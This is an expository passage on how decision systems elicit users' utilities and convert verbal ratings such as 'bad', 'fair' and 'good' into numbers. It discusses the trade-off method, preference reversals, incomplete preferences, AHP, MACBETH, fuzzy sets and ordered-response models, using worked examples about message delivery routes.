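Wakker and Deneffe designed a method that gives the right utilities even if a person distorts probabilities. They asked 54 students and medical residents to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which. The usual operation would give them five more years of life if they had the first disease and six if they had the second. A new operation would give them only two years with the first disease, but $Y$ years with the second. Participants said what value of $Y$ would make the operations equally good, and the average was 11.3.

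The next question replaced the six years with the participant's own answer, so an average participant would now have 11.3 years with the second disease under the usual operation. The average new answer was 17.0 years. If $q$ is the weight that someone gives to having the second disease, the two answers imply

$$q\,[u(11.3) - u(6)] = (1-q)\,[u(5) - u(2)],$$
$$q\,[u(17.0) - u(11.3)] = (1-q)\,[u(5) - u(2)].$$

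The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from 6 to 11.3 years adds as much utility as the step from 11.3 to 17.0. The value of $q$ doesn't matter as long as it stays the same across questions, so it can be a distorted weight, or the probability can be unknown. The interviewer can even say that the second disease is "probably" the right diagnosis without finding out what the person means by "probably".

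Two more questions gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has utility 0 and 31.5 years has utility 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Twenty of the participants also valued their own answers with standard gambles, which gave average utilities of 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. A similar experiment with money gave a smaller gap, with standard-gamble averages of 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793. These samples were small, the choices were hypothetical, and the trade-off questions always came first, so the order may explain some of the difference.

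With Tversky and Kahneman's values, the correction formula turns the three averages from the life-duration experiment into about 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61. The first two are now closer to the trade-off utilities of 0.25 and 0.5, but the third is slightly further from 0.75 than before. This is only a rough check, because the formula applies to individual answers, not averages.

The trade-off method takes one more question than the other methods to get the same number of utilities, and people find it harder at first because they have to compare two gambles. Errors accumulate because each answer is used in the next question. Sixteen of 81 participants in the two experiments seem to have avoided the difficulty by adding the same amount each time. The proof also assumes that the person sees all the outcomes being valued as gains or all as losses, so loss aversion can still affect the result.

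The trade-off method's most important limitation for users who answer in words is that it needs outcomes that can vary in small steps. A system can vary the length of a delay, but it can't present an outcome slightly better than "fair" if the only labels are bad, fair and good. *Equal Tails* describes a simpler approach in which all the gambles in a comparison have the same range of outcomes. With this change, certainty equivalents and comparisons between gambles gave results consistent with those of the trade-off method.

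### Preferences that form during the questions

So far we have assumed that the user has a utility for each outcome and that a bad question distorts it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that people may not have fixed utilities at all, which is a more serious problem. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $50. Many people choose the first bet when offered both, but ask a higher price for the second when selling them separately.

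This is a *preference reversal*. A selling price is a certainty equivalent, so someone who asks $8 for the first bet and $14 for the second has ranked the second higher. No set of utilities can fit both his prices and his choice of the first. One explanation is that people give more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to give, so they think more about the size of the prize when they set a price and more about the chance of winning when they choose.

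Slovic, Tversky and others concluded that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. On this view, a person has values and habits of thought but no stored ranking of every gamble, and the form of the question helps determine the answer. If the person had no number before being asked, a better question can't uncover one.

The economist Charles Plott argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. Someone who has never used an interface may be unable to say how much she likes it, so some of Hui and Boutilier's participants tried the options before answering.

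Some preferences also remain stable however the question is asked. The Murcia experiment used two health states that were alike in most respects, except that one made work, study and leisure activities impossible. Every participant whose answers the researchers analysed consistently gave that state worse values, although the numbers varied a good deal between methods. A system can therefore be more confident about which outcome someone prefers than about how much she prefers it.

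A conversation can also change people's preferences by giving them reasons. In an example from the literature on qualitative decision theory, a man tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. The planner describes several ways of doing it, and the man dislikes them all. He can't give a good reason for retiring at 60 when asked. He picked the age more or less arbitrarily, and his reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much stronger. When he also learns that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied, he decides to keep working for at least five years and try to enjoy his job more.

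A system that gave retirement at 60 a high utility from the start would have planned for something he didn't want. Seeing the consequences and having to explain himself helped. More precise questions wouldn't have, since he could have named a probability in a standard gamble as arbitrarily as he named the age. Wakker and Deneffe similarly intend the trade-off method for sessions in which an analyst points out inconsistencies and the client resolves them.

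But a system that helps users form their preferences can also steer those preferences. If the planner had earned a commission on pension contributions, he could have asked the same questions and mentioned the same unhappy retirees to keep his client at work.

### Considering two options and ranking neither

The man in the example had no settled preference about his retirement because he hadn't thought about it enough, and he formed one once he had. A preference is *incomplete* when someone has thought about both options and still ranks neither above the other. For instance, a woman may have spent months considering whether her father should live with her or in a good care home nearby, and understand both options, but still not think either is better.

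She isn't indifferent between the two options either. If they were equally good, a discount of ten dollars a month on the care home's fees would make it the better choice, but the discount doesn't help her decide.

Kreinovich adapts the halving procedure to users who can answer "I cannot decide". Suppose a user prefers the late message to any gamble with less than a 0.4 chance of prompt delivery, prefers any gamble with more than a 0.8 chance, and can't decide in between. At 0.5 she says she can't decide, so the system starts two searches, one below 0.5 for the point where she begins to prefer the late message and one above 0.5 for the point where she begins to prefer the gamble. Questions at 0.25 and 0.375 place the first point between 0.375 and 0.5, and questions at 0.75 and 0.875 place the second between 0.75 and 0.875.

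The range from 0.4 to 0.8 describes her preferences, not a gap in the system's information about them, so further questions won't reduce it to a single number. Because the range contains 0.6, her preferences don't determine which route is better.

Treating "I cannot decide" as "equally good" is a mistake. In Kreinovich's argument, a user knows nothing about some option, so she can't compare it with any gamble. If the system takes this as indifference, it will exchange a 99.9% chance of the best outcome for the unknown option, and then exchange that option for a 0.1% chance of the best outcome. She couldn't rank the two sides of either exchange, but after both she has lost almost all her chance of the best outcome.

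### Users who don't want to answer

Other users could give a number but would rather not, and the simplest reason is effort. Nine of the 54 participants in Wakker and Deneffe's life-duration experiment didn't provide usable data. One said he couldn't answer the questions, three left some blank, and five gave answers that implied they preferred a shorter life, which suggests they had misunderstood. In the money experiment, the researchers discarded the answers of 6 of the 42 participants. Two participants in Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's experiment refused to make trade-offs, while 49 others answered.

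Ordinary users would probably give up more often than Wakker and Deneffe's participants, who already knew about probabilities and whose sessions took only about 20 minutes. Only one participant responded "I can't answer", but the other 53 may not all have had definite preferences, because the questionnaire required a number and they could have guessed.

Researchers also discard answers that may be sincere. In Murcia, they excluded 19 of the 65 participants from the analysis of the worse health state because these people didn't always prefer more years in it. Someone who would rather not live for 38 years in pain and unable to work may have understood the question. A system that assumes more is always better would get this person's preferences badly wrong.

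Some people object to the trade-off itself. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call values that people refuse to trade for anything else, particularly money, *protected values*. A user might say that no benefit would justify any risk of exposing her patients' medical records. Suppose exposure is the worst outcome, and she must choose between sending the records late for certain and a gamble that either delivers them promptly or exposes them. If she rejects the gamble at every probability of prompt delivery below 1, late delivery must have a utility of 1, the same as prompt delivery. But she prefers prompt delivery, so no utilities fit her answers. Her answers violate continuity, one of the four conditions of expected utility theory.

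Protected values may be less absolute than people say they are. A user who says that records must never be exposed may still send them over a secure network every day, although no network is perfectly safe. Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often gave up such positions after considering counterexamples, or when the harm was small and very unlikely. A system could therefore ask about realistic risks instead of a gamble with a large chance of disaster.

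But the question can offend people whatever the probabilities are. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a child's transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. People who feel this way may think that answering a standard gamble about a life is wrong in itself.

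Users may also withhold numbers to protect their privacy. A seller who knows that a customer would pay $200 more for a direct flight can raise the price by almost that much. Utilities for medical outcomes can reveal what someone thinks about disability or abortion. A bound query reveals less than a standard gamble, because the system learns only a limit on the utility, but a long series of bound queries reveals nearly as much.

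When a system acts for one person only, she has little reason to lie about her preferences, since a false answer can only lead it to choose something worse for her. The situation is different when a system divides things among several users. Suppose Ann and Ben each need to transfer a large file, and only one transfer can run at a time. The system has a morning slot and a noon slot, and it chooses the arrangement with the highest total utility:

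| | Morning | Noon | No slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If both answer honestly, Ann gets noon and Ben gets the morning, for a total utility of 1.6. If Ann claims that noon is worth only 0.3 to her, the system calculates 1.3 for that arrangement and 1.5 for the reverse, so it gives her the morning. Her true utility rises from 0.6 to 1, Ben's falls from 1 to 0.5, and the true total falls to 1.5. She could do the same with words by calling noon "bad" when she thinks it's fair.

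Payments can sometimes remove the incentive to lie. If the system gives a single slot to the highest bidder and charges the second-highest bid, each user does best by bidding what the slot is worth to her. Bidding more changes the result only if it makes her pay more than the slot is worth to her, and bidding less changes it only if she loses a slot she could have had for less than that. But users then have to express their preferences in money and reveal them to whoever runs the auction.

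### What "I cannot say" permits a system to infer

Suppose a user answers "I cannot say" to a bound query with probability $p$. If she has considered both options and ranks neither above the other, the system can infer that $p$ lies within the range where her preference is incomplete. If she hasn't thought about the question or doesn't understand it, the system can't infer anything about her utilities yet, and should explain the options or show her their consequences. If she understands the question but doesn't want to answer, the system also can't infer whether her utility is above or below $p$.

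A single "I cannot say" button doesn't record why a user chose it. The system could offer separate answers, such as "neither is better", "I need to know more" and "I would rather not say". Only the first describes how the two options compare, and even it doesn't imply that they are equally good.

If a user refuses to answer another question, the system can still use her earlier answers. For example, if she has said she prefers the late message to a gamble with a 0.65 chance of prompt delivery, $f$ is at least 0.65, and the system can choose the slow route.

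## How systems turn labels into numbers

When a user calls a late delivery "fair", the label doesn't show whether the delivery's utility $f$ is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). The slow route is better than the fast one only if it is. A *conversion* assigns numbers to labels so that the system can calculate expected utilities. Designers have at least six ways to do this, and their choice can determine whether "fair" is above or below 0.6.

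### Equal spacing

In the simplest conversion, the user only chooses a label, and the system treats all steps between neighbouring labels as equal. On a scale from 0 to $n$, mark $m$ becomes $m/n$, so a 7 out of 10 becomes 0.7. If bad, fair and good are marks 0, 1 and 2, then $f$ = 1/2 and the system sends the message by the fast route.

The number depends on the other words on the list. If the designer adds "poor" between "bad" and "fair", "fair" becomes mark 2 out of 3, $f$ rises to 2/3, and the system switches to the slow route, even though the user's opinion of a late message may not have changed.

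Lorkowski and Kreinovich, in *Likert-Scale Fuzzy Uncertainty from a Traditional Decision Making Viewpoint*, derive a similar rule for labels that express how certain someone is. Suppose we know only that the numbers for $n$ labels lie between 0 and 1 and increase along the list. With no reason to think one increasing combination more likely than another, they treat all of them as equally likely and give each label its average. For two labels and multiples of 0.1, there are 55 combinations, and the averages are 0.3 and 0.7. As the grid becomes finer, the average for label $i$ approaches

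$$\frac{i}{n+1}.$$

Three labels get 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Since the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, we can rescale these to 0, 1/2 and 1, which are again equally spaced.

One criticism is that this average describes the designer's ignorance rather than the user. If $f$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a 40% chance that the slow route is better for her, and always choosing the fast route loses 0.08 of utility on average. The average also depends on whether the designer applies this assumption to $f$ or to some function of it. Applying it to the square of $f$ gives an average $f$ of 2/3, and the system then chooses the slow route. The case for equal spacing is that it takes no effort from the user, and that a system that can't ask her anything else has to use some number.

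### Fuzzy sets

A *fuzzy set* has members to different degrees, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced the idea in 1965 to handle words such as "big" that have no sharp boundary. A designer could use a fuzzy set to represent "fair" as a range of utilities. The designer might decide that 0.65 is completely fair, that nothing below 0.2 or above 0.8 is fair at all, and that the degree changes linearly between these points. A utility of 0.5 is then fair to degree (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.65 − 0.2) = 0.67. "Bad" might fall from degree 1 at 0 to degree 0 at 0.3, and "good" might rise from degree 0 at 0.7 to degree 1 at 1.

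To choose an action, the system usually has to reduce each range to one number, a step known as *defuzzification*. Many systems use the centre of gravity of the shape, which for a triangle is the average of its three corners. This gives 0.1 for bad, 0.55 for fair and 0.9 for good. After moving bad to 0 and good to 1,

$$f = \frac{0.55 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} \approx 0.56.$$

Other systems use the number with the highest degree, which gives 0, 0.65 and 1. With the same fuzzy sets, the system therefore takes the fast route if it uses centres of gravity and the slow route if it uses peaks.

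Often the designer sets the degrees by drawing the shapes, and the user never sees them. If the system asks her instead, a common method, according to Lorkowski and Kreinovich, is to have her mark her confidence on a scale from 0 to $n$ and divide the mark by $n$. This brings back equal spacing, and it requires her to judge whether a utility of 0.5 counts as "fair", which is harder than calling a late message "fair".

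Lorkowski and Kreinovich argue that fuzzy methods succeed in control and decision making because people's marks reflect both how probable something is and how much it matters. That mixture is a drawback when a system calculates expected utility, because the system multiplies each utility by a probability. If the utility already reflects a probability, the calculation counts it twice.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

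Comparing outcomes gives the system more information than labelling them one at a time. In the *Analytic Hierarchy Process* (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the user says in words how strongly she prefers one item to another, and the system converts the answer to a ratio. In *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, Saaty (1977) assigns 1 to equal importance, 3 to weak, 5 to strong, 7 to demonstrated and 9 to absolute importance, with the even numbers for judgements in between. Later versions call these levels equal, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme.

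Suppose the user moderately prefers a prompt message to a late one, moderately prefers a late message to none, and strongly prefers a prompt message to none. The system enters these ratios in a table and fills in the reverse comparisons with their reciprocals:

| | Prompt | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Late | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Never | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

Her answers conflict. If prompt is worth three times late, and late is worth three times never, prompt should be worth nine times never, but "strong" stands for five. No three weights fit all her answers, so the system solves

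$$\lambda\, w_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, w_j$$

for the weights $w_i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the ratio in row $i$ and column $j$ and $\lambda$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. Each product $a_{ij}w_j$ is one estimate of $w_i$, and the equation makes every weight proportional to the average of its estimates. In mathematical terms, the weights are the principal eigenvector of the table.

The solution is 0.637 for prompt, 0.258 for late and 0.105 for never. Prompt is now 2.47 times late, late is 2.47 times never, and prompt is 6.08 times never. The three judgements conflicted by a factor of 9/5, and the procedure spread this evenly by changing each one by a factor of about 1.22. Rescaling so that never is 0 and prompt is 1 gives an $f$ of about 0.29, so the system chooses the fast route.

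With perfectly consistent answers about $n$ items, $\lambda$ equals $n$. Otherwise it is larger, and Saaty measures the inconsistency by

$$CI = \frac{\lambda - n}{n - 1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 3.039, so the index is 0.019. Saaty divides this by the average index for tables filled in at random, which was 0.416 for three items in his sample of 50, giving a ratio of 0.046. AHP practitioners accept ratios up to 0.1 and otherwise ask the user to reconsider. If she had called the preference for a prompt message over none only "moderate", the ratio would have been 0.16 and the system would have asked her to reconsider. Saaty warns that revising answers to make them more consistent doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the truth.

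Saaty's evidence for the method comes mainly from quantities with known values. In one test, pairwise judgements of how far six cities are from Philadelphia gave Tokyo 0.397 of the total distance (the true share is 0.361), London 0.164 (0.177) and Montreal 0.027 (0.019). In another, people compared the brightness of four objects at different distances from a lamp. Their second set of judgements produced weights of 0.62, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.06, almost exactly what the inverse square law predicts. Saaty also tried 25 other sets of numbers in five applications, and the scale from 1 to 9 gave the best results overall.

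These results support using the AHP to estimate distance and brightness, which have a natural zero. Utility has no natural zero, so adding 1 to every utility changes the ratios between them without changing any decision. A user who says that a prompt message is "three times as good" as a late one must have some zero in mind, but her answer doesn't specify it. If she considers a lost message worth nothing, she can't compare it with the others, because the AHP excludes items of weight zero. That leaves only the comparison between prompt and late, so $f$ becomes 1/3.

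Reading words as ratios also pushes "fair" towards "bad". If the user's answers are consistent and she gives the same word, with ratio $r$, for both steps, then the value of "fair" is $f = 1/(r+1)$. This is 1/4 for two moderate preferences and below 1/2 for every word stronger than "equal".

### A dispute over the order of judgements

Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, object that AHP weights can reverse a user's judgement of which of two preferences is stronger. In one example with five options, a user strongly prefers option 1 to option 4 and very strongly prefers option 4 to option 5, which the AHP converts to ratios of 5 and 7. The resulting weights put option 1 at 4.2 times option 4 but option 4 at only 3.7 times option 5, so the preference she called weaker comes out stronger. Other weights would have kept all her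 judgements in order. The inconsistency ratio is only 0.05, too low to prompt the system to ask her again. Bana e Costa and Vansnick also find five such reversals in one of Saaty's own examples, which compares the wealth of seven countries.

Korhonen (2008), in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, replies that the other comparisons also provide evidence about each pair. In the example, option 1 is 9 times option 5 and 5 times option 4, which implies that option 4 is 1.8 times option 5. The comparisons with options 2 and 3 imply ratios of 2.25 and 4. The geometric mean of these three ratios and the stated 7 is 3.3, close to the AHP's 3.7. He thinks the 7 conflicts with the user's other answers and that the weights rightly reflect this.

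That is a reasonable way to treat noisy answers, but the scale itself causes some of the noise. To be consistent with ratios of 5 and 7, the user would have had to put option 1 at 35 times option 5, but the strongest word on the scale stands for 9. Korhonen changes that 9 to 35 when he alters the table to agree with the 7. Saaty's remedy for widely differing items is to group those of similar size, with neighbouring groups sharing one item to link their scales. The user then has to answer questions about each group.

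Bana e Costa and Vansnick have a further example that is harder to answer. Someone strongly prefers option 1 to option 3 but only moderately prefers 2 to 4. She also moderately prefers 3 to 4, while her preference for 1 over 2 lies between equal and moderate. If stronger words must mean larger ratios, her answers require both

$$\frac{w_1}{w_3} > \frac{w_2}{w_4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{w_3}{w_4} > \frac{w_1}{w_2}.$$

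Multiplying out the inequalities shows that $w_1w_4$ must be both greater and less than $w_2w_3$, so no weights can satisfy them. Yet the inconsistency ratio is 0.03, lower than in the examples where suitable weights exist. The AHP's test therefore can't detect whether the user's words fit any scale that respects their order.

### MACBETH

Bana e Costa and Vansnick had already developed a procedure around that requirement, called MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique). *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) surveys its theory. The user again compares outcomes in words, but the words now describe how much the outcomes differ in value. The usual choices are very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme, with a separate answer for no difference.

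The system finds numbers that put the differences in the same order as the words, using a *linear program*, a calculation that minimizes or maximizes a sum subject to linear constraints. In a common version, the categories are numbered from 1 (very weak) to 6 (extreme). The worst outcome gets 0, and each difference must be at least as large as its category number. A difference in a higher category must also exceed one in a lower category by at least the gap between the two category numbers. Among the scales that meet these conditions, the program chooses the one with the lowest score for the best outcome.

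Suppose the user gives the same three answers as before, now about differences: moderate between prompt and late, moderate between late and never, and strong between prompt and never. Moderate is category 3 and strong is category 4. Late must score at least 3 and prompt at least 3 more, so the program gives late 3 and prompt 6, and $f$ = 0.5. The difference between prompt and never is 6, which meets the minimum of 4. Her answers are therefore consistent as differences, although they conflict when the AHP multiplies them.

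If she says that prompt is strongly better than late, late is better than never, and prompt is only moderately better than never, the program has no solution, because the difference between prompt and never can't be smaller than the difference between prompt and late. The system then has to find which judgements clash and ask her to revise at least one. MACBETH would also catch the contradictory answers that pass the AHP's test, because they have no solution when read as differences.

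Consistency doesn't make the answer unique. In the small example, any $f$ strictly between 0 and 1 respects the order of her three judgements. The program gave 0.5 because of the minimum sizes and the instruction to keep the top score low. Suppose she instead calls the difference between prompt and late weak, and both other differences strong. Late must then be closer to prompt than to never, so $f$ is above 0.5. The program returns 4 for late and 6 for prompt, which makes $f$ 0.67 and selects the slow route. But 0.55 fits her words equally well and would select the fast route.

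In an early paper on the method, Bana e Costa and Vansnick present its simple verbal questions as a replacement for the very difficult ones that classical measurement requires, and treat the resulting scale as a basis for discussion. Treating the scale this way is a good defence of the method when an analyst shows the client the numbers and asks whether they look right, but a much weaker one when an automated system acts on the first solution.

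### Calibrating labels with gambles

None of the conversions described so far involves asking the user about risk. At best, they measure how much better she considers one guaranteed outcome than another, which may differ from utility, as with the holiday in Bangkok. *Calibration* fixes this by using standard gambles or bound queries to assign each label a utility. For example, the system picks a typical outcome that she calls fair, finds its utility, and uses that number for everything else she calls fair.

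Aliev, Huseynov and Kreinovich, in *Decision Making under Interval and Fuzzy Uncertainty*, use repeated halving to find the utility of a single outcome, and the same procedure can assign a number to a label. For the user whose $f$ was 0.7, three bound queries narrowed $f$ to between 0.625 and 0.75. The midpoint, about 0.69, can't be off by more than 0.0625. The system chooses the slow route, which is the better choice for every value in that range.

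Sometimes the range doesn't shrink because the user can't decide. Aliev and colleagues propose using its midpoint in that case too. More generally, they give a range from $\underline{u}$ to $\overline{u}$ the value

$$\alpha\,\overline{u} + (1-\alpha)\,\underline{u},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 for complete pessimism to 1 for complete optimism. Their argument for $\alpha$ = 1/2 uses an event about which the user knows nothing. A bet that gives the best outcome if the event happens, and the worst otherwise, could be worth anything from 0 to 1, so its value is $\alpha$. The opposite bet is also worth $\alpha$. A coin toss between the two bets should therefore be worth $\alpha$ as well. But the coin toss gives the best outcome with probability 1/2 whether or not the event happens, so $\alpha$ must be 1/2.

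Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities could reject this argument. She might value each bet at 0.3 because she doesn't know her chances, but value the coin toss, whose chances she knows, at 0.5. For the user who couldn't decide between 0.4 and 0.8, the midpoint of 0.6 makes the two routes equal, so the system would treat her as indifferent although she isn't.

The main objection to calibration is that it brings back the questions that labels were supposed to avoid, along with their biases. Standard gambles in particular tend to give utilities that are too high. But labels still greatly reduce the number of questions. With five labels, the system has to find utilities for only the middle three, whether there are ten outcomes or ten million. Four bound queries per label would narrow each utility to a range of 1/16. This saving depends on treating all outcomes with the same label as equally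 good. If one "fair" outcome has utility 0.45 and another 0.7, the system will use the same number for both.

### Fitting cut-points to ratings

Statisticians use *ordered-response models* to estimate where the boundaries between labels lie. The model gives each outcome a position $v$ on a continuous scale. When the user rates the outcome, a random error shifts that position, and her label depends on where the result falls among a set of cut-points. With three labels there are two cut-points, $\tau_1$ between bad and fair and $\tau_2$ between fair and good, so that

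$$P(\text{bad}) = F(\tau_1 - v), \qquad P(\text{fair}) = F(\tau_2 - v) - F(\tau_1 - v).$$

The label "good" gets the remaining probability. In an *ordered logit* model, $F$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and in an *ordered probit* model it is the cumulative normal distribution. A program chooses the positions and cut-points that make the recorded ratings most probable.

Suppose a user has rated many deliveries, and an ordered logit model puts prompt delivery at 0, lowers the position by 0.5 for each hour of delay, and puts a lost message at −4. The cut-points between bad, fair and good are −2.5 and −0.5. A two-hour delay is at −1, so she will call it good with probability 0.38, fair with probability 0.44 and bad with probability 0.18. If we take the positions as utilities and rescale them so that a lost message is 0 and prompt delivery is 1, the two-hour delay has utility 0.75.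 A five-hour delay has utility 0.375, and she will still call it fair with probability 0.38.

In this model, "fair" is a band of utilities centred on 0.625. The system can use each outcome's position in the band instead of one number for the label. It would then choose the slow route if "late" meant two hours and the fast route if it meant five. Equal spacing and calibration give both delays the same utility if the user calls both fair.

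This method needs many ratings. A designer can pool ratings from many users, but the basic model then assumes that they all share the same cut-points. A deeper problem is that the unit of the scale comes from the random errors. Two outcomes are far apart on the scale if the user rarely confuses them, even if the difference matters little to her. The spacing also depends on the assumption that the errors are the same size everywhere. If she judges short delays more precisely than long ones, the model will exaggerate the differences between short delays.

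A designer can test the model's assumptions by checking how well it predicts ratings that weren't used to fit it, and by comparing it with a model that makes different assumptions about errors or cut-points. To test equal spacing this way, the designer would need to collect more information from users.

Ratings of certain outcomes still don't reveal attitudes to risk, whereas choices between gambles do. If the user repeatedly chooses between the late message and a gamble with probability $p$ of prompt delivery, the system can assume that she takes the late message with probability

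$$F\!\left(\frac{f-p}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ measures how erratic her choices are. With $f$ = 0.7 and $s$ = 0.05, she would take the late message 88% of the time at $p$ = 0.6. The system estimates $f$ from all her choices together, so one careless answer doesn't rule out the correct value as it does in simple halving.

### What the user has to do

The procedures differ greatly in how much they ask of someone who has five labels to place:

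| Procedure | What the user adds to her labels | Extra answers for five labels | Do the questions involve risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing | Nothing | 0 | No |
| Fuzzy sets | Nothing, or the shape of each range | 0, or about three per label | No |
| AHP | Strength of preference, read as ratios | Up to 10 | No |
| MACBETH | Size of each difference, in words | Up to 10 | No |
| Calibration | Choices between an outcome and a gamble | About 12 | Yes |
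| Ordered-response model | Many ratings | Often dozens | No, unless fitted to choices between gambles |

The AHP and MACBETH could work with four comparisons, one for each pair of neighbouring labels, but the system would then have no redundant answers for checking consistency. Both methods let people answer in words, which Bana e Costa and Vansnick consider a main reason for the AHP's popularity. Calibration takes only slightly more answers than a full set of comparisons, but each calibration answer requires the user to think about probabilities.

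A system can save the harder questions for decisions that depend on the answers. It can start with equal spacing and calculate how far $f$ would have to move before another action became better. If the slow route were best for every $f$ above 0.1, a rough conversion would be enough. In the message example, the boundary is 0.6 and equal spacing puts $f$ at 0.5, which is close enough that a bound query at 0.6 is worth the user's time.

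## What conversion loses of the user's meaning

In the message example, equal spacing puts the utility $f$ of a late ("fair") delivery at 0.5. The slow route A then has expected utility 0.5 and the fast route B has 0.6, so the system chooses B. But the user would have given the same three labels whether her own $f$ was 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. If it is 0.3, B is the right choice despite the conversion error. If it is 0.7, A would have been better by 0.1, and if it is 0.9, because she hardly minds a delay as long as the message arrives, A would have been better by 0.3.

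### How renumbering reverses a comparison

Any three increasing numbers fit the labels bad, fair and good. Measurement theorists call a statement about such numbers *meaningful* if it stays true whichever three are used. If a user rates prompt delivery above late delivery, the statement that prompt delivery has a higher number is meaningful. A comparison of averages may not be. Suppose all of supplier A's deliveries are fair, while 60% of supplier B's are good and 40% are bad. B has the higher average if the numbers are 0, 0.5 and 1, but A does if they are 0, 0.7 and 1.

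Some comparisons of averages do hold for every set of increasing numbers. To find them, write the averages in terms of the gaps between neighbouring labels. If there are $K$ labels and $\Delta_k$ is the gap between label $k$ and the next one up, then

$$EU(A) - EU(B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Delta_k\,\big[P_A(\text{above } k) - P_B(\text{above } k)\big].$$

In the message example, the gap from bad to fair is $f$ and the gap from fair to good is $1-f$. Route A is certain to give something better than bad, and B does so with probability 0.6. Route A never gives anything better than fair, and B does so with probability 0.6. The difference is therefore

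$$f\,(1 - 0.6) + (1-f)(0 - 0.6) = f - 0.6.$$

The gaps are all positive, so if the brackets all have the same sign, the same action is better however the labels are spaced. Here some brackets are positive and others negative, so widening the gaps with positive brackets enough makes A better, and widening the others enough makes B better. This happens when one action leads to middling outcomes and the other to a mixture of good and bad ones.

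Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use the same breakdown to study surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. They also need a measure of how uneven a spacing is, and they take the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the largest standard deviation the gaps could have:

$$C = \frac{SD(\Delta)}{\max SD(\Delta)}.$$

$C$ is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. For three labels, it simplifies to $C = |2f - 1|$. The better route changes at $f = 0.6$, where $C$ is 0.2. $C$ is 0.4 at $f = 0.7$ and 0.8 at $f = 0.9$.

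### How evenly people space their answers

For a 2026 revision of their paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each participant then saw a line with a slider for every possible answer. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and the others started in random places. Participants moved them until the distances between sliders matched how they had understood the scale. Before the task, they had to reproduce an uneven spacing to show that they understood it, and they then had to spend at least a minute on it.

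The researchers' preferred estimate leaves out people who failed the checks. It also allows for participants who didn't bother to move the sliders all the way, and it counts a nearly even spacing as exactly even if the participant confirmed meaning it to be even. The average $C$ was 0.174, and other ways of treating the data gave between 0.15 and 0.20. Sliders left in their random starting places would have given about 0.3, so participants spaced the answers more evenly than chance would, but not equally.

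Moving ten or so sliders is an odd task, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the result with three other methods. These methods could all be wrong, but they would have to be wrong for different reasons. In the first, they told about half of the participants, chosen at random, to treat the scale as evenly spaced, and measured how far the other participants' answers differed. This gave a $C$ of 0.12. In the second, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height. The average height of the people who chose each number shows how far apart the numbers are, and $C$ came to 0.14. The same test with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. The third used data from a study by Correa Mackliff, in which participants stated the size of each gap directly, and gave 0.12.

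If users spaced "bad", "fair" and "good" with a $C$ of 0.174, $f$ would be either 0.41 or 0.59. Assuming equal spacing would then lead to the right route in the message example, but only narrowly. However, a row of eleven numerals encourages people to space their answers evenly, while nothing about the word "fair" suggests that it belongs halfway between "bad" and "good". The survey therefore probably understates how uneven the spacing of a list of words can be.

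An average also hides how much people differ. If one user's $f$ is 0.3 and another's is 0.8, a designer who carefully measured both and gave "fair" their average of 0.55 would send both messages by the fast route, and the second user would lose 0.2. In the slider experiment, about 36% of the participants who passed the checks said they meant the gaps to be equal. Roughly another third had a $C$ below 0.2. The remaining 30% or so were above 0.2, including a small minority above 0.5. If the same were true of three words, a designer who assumed equal spacing would choose the wrong route for everyone in that 30% who placed "fair" nearer to "good".

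A designer also could not easily identify those users, because the participants' education, ethnicity and other characteristics together explained less than 6% of the variation in $C$. To find out how a particular user spaces her labels, the system has to ask her.

### Unequal outcomes with the same label

Even a system that assigns the right number to "fair" can choose the wrong option if the user calls several outcomes fair. Suppose she uses the word for both a two-hour delay and a five-hour delay, whose utilities to her are 0.75 and 0.375, and a lost message has utility 0. One route always takes five hours. Another takes two hours but loses one message in twenty. If the system gives both delays the same utility $f$, the first route has expected utility $f$ and the second $0.95f$, so it chooses the five-hour route. By the user's utilities, that route is worth 0.375 and the other about 0.71.

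No number for "fair" prevents this mistake, since $f$ is always greater than $0.95f$. The user would readily have said that two hours was better than five, but the system lost that information when it gave both delays the same label. It then avoided a small risk regardless of the extra delay, because it calculated no benefit from taking the risk.

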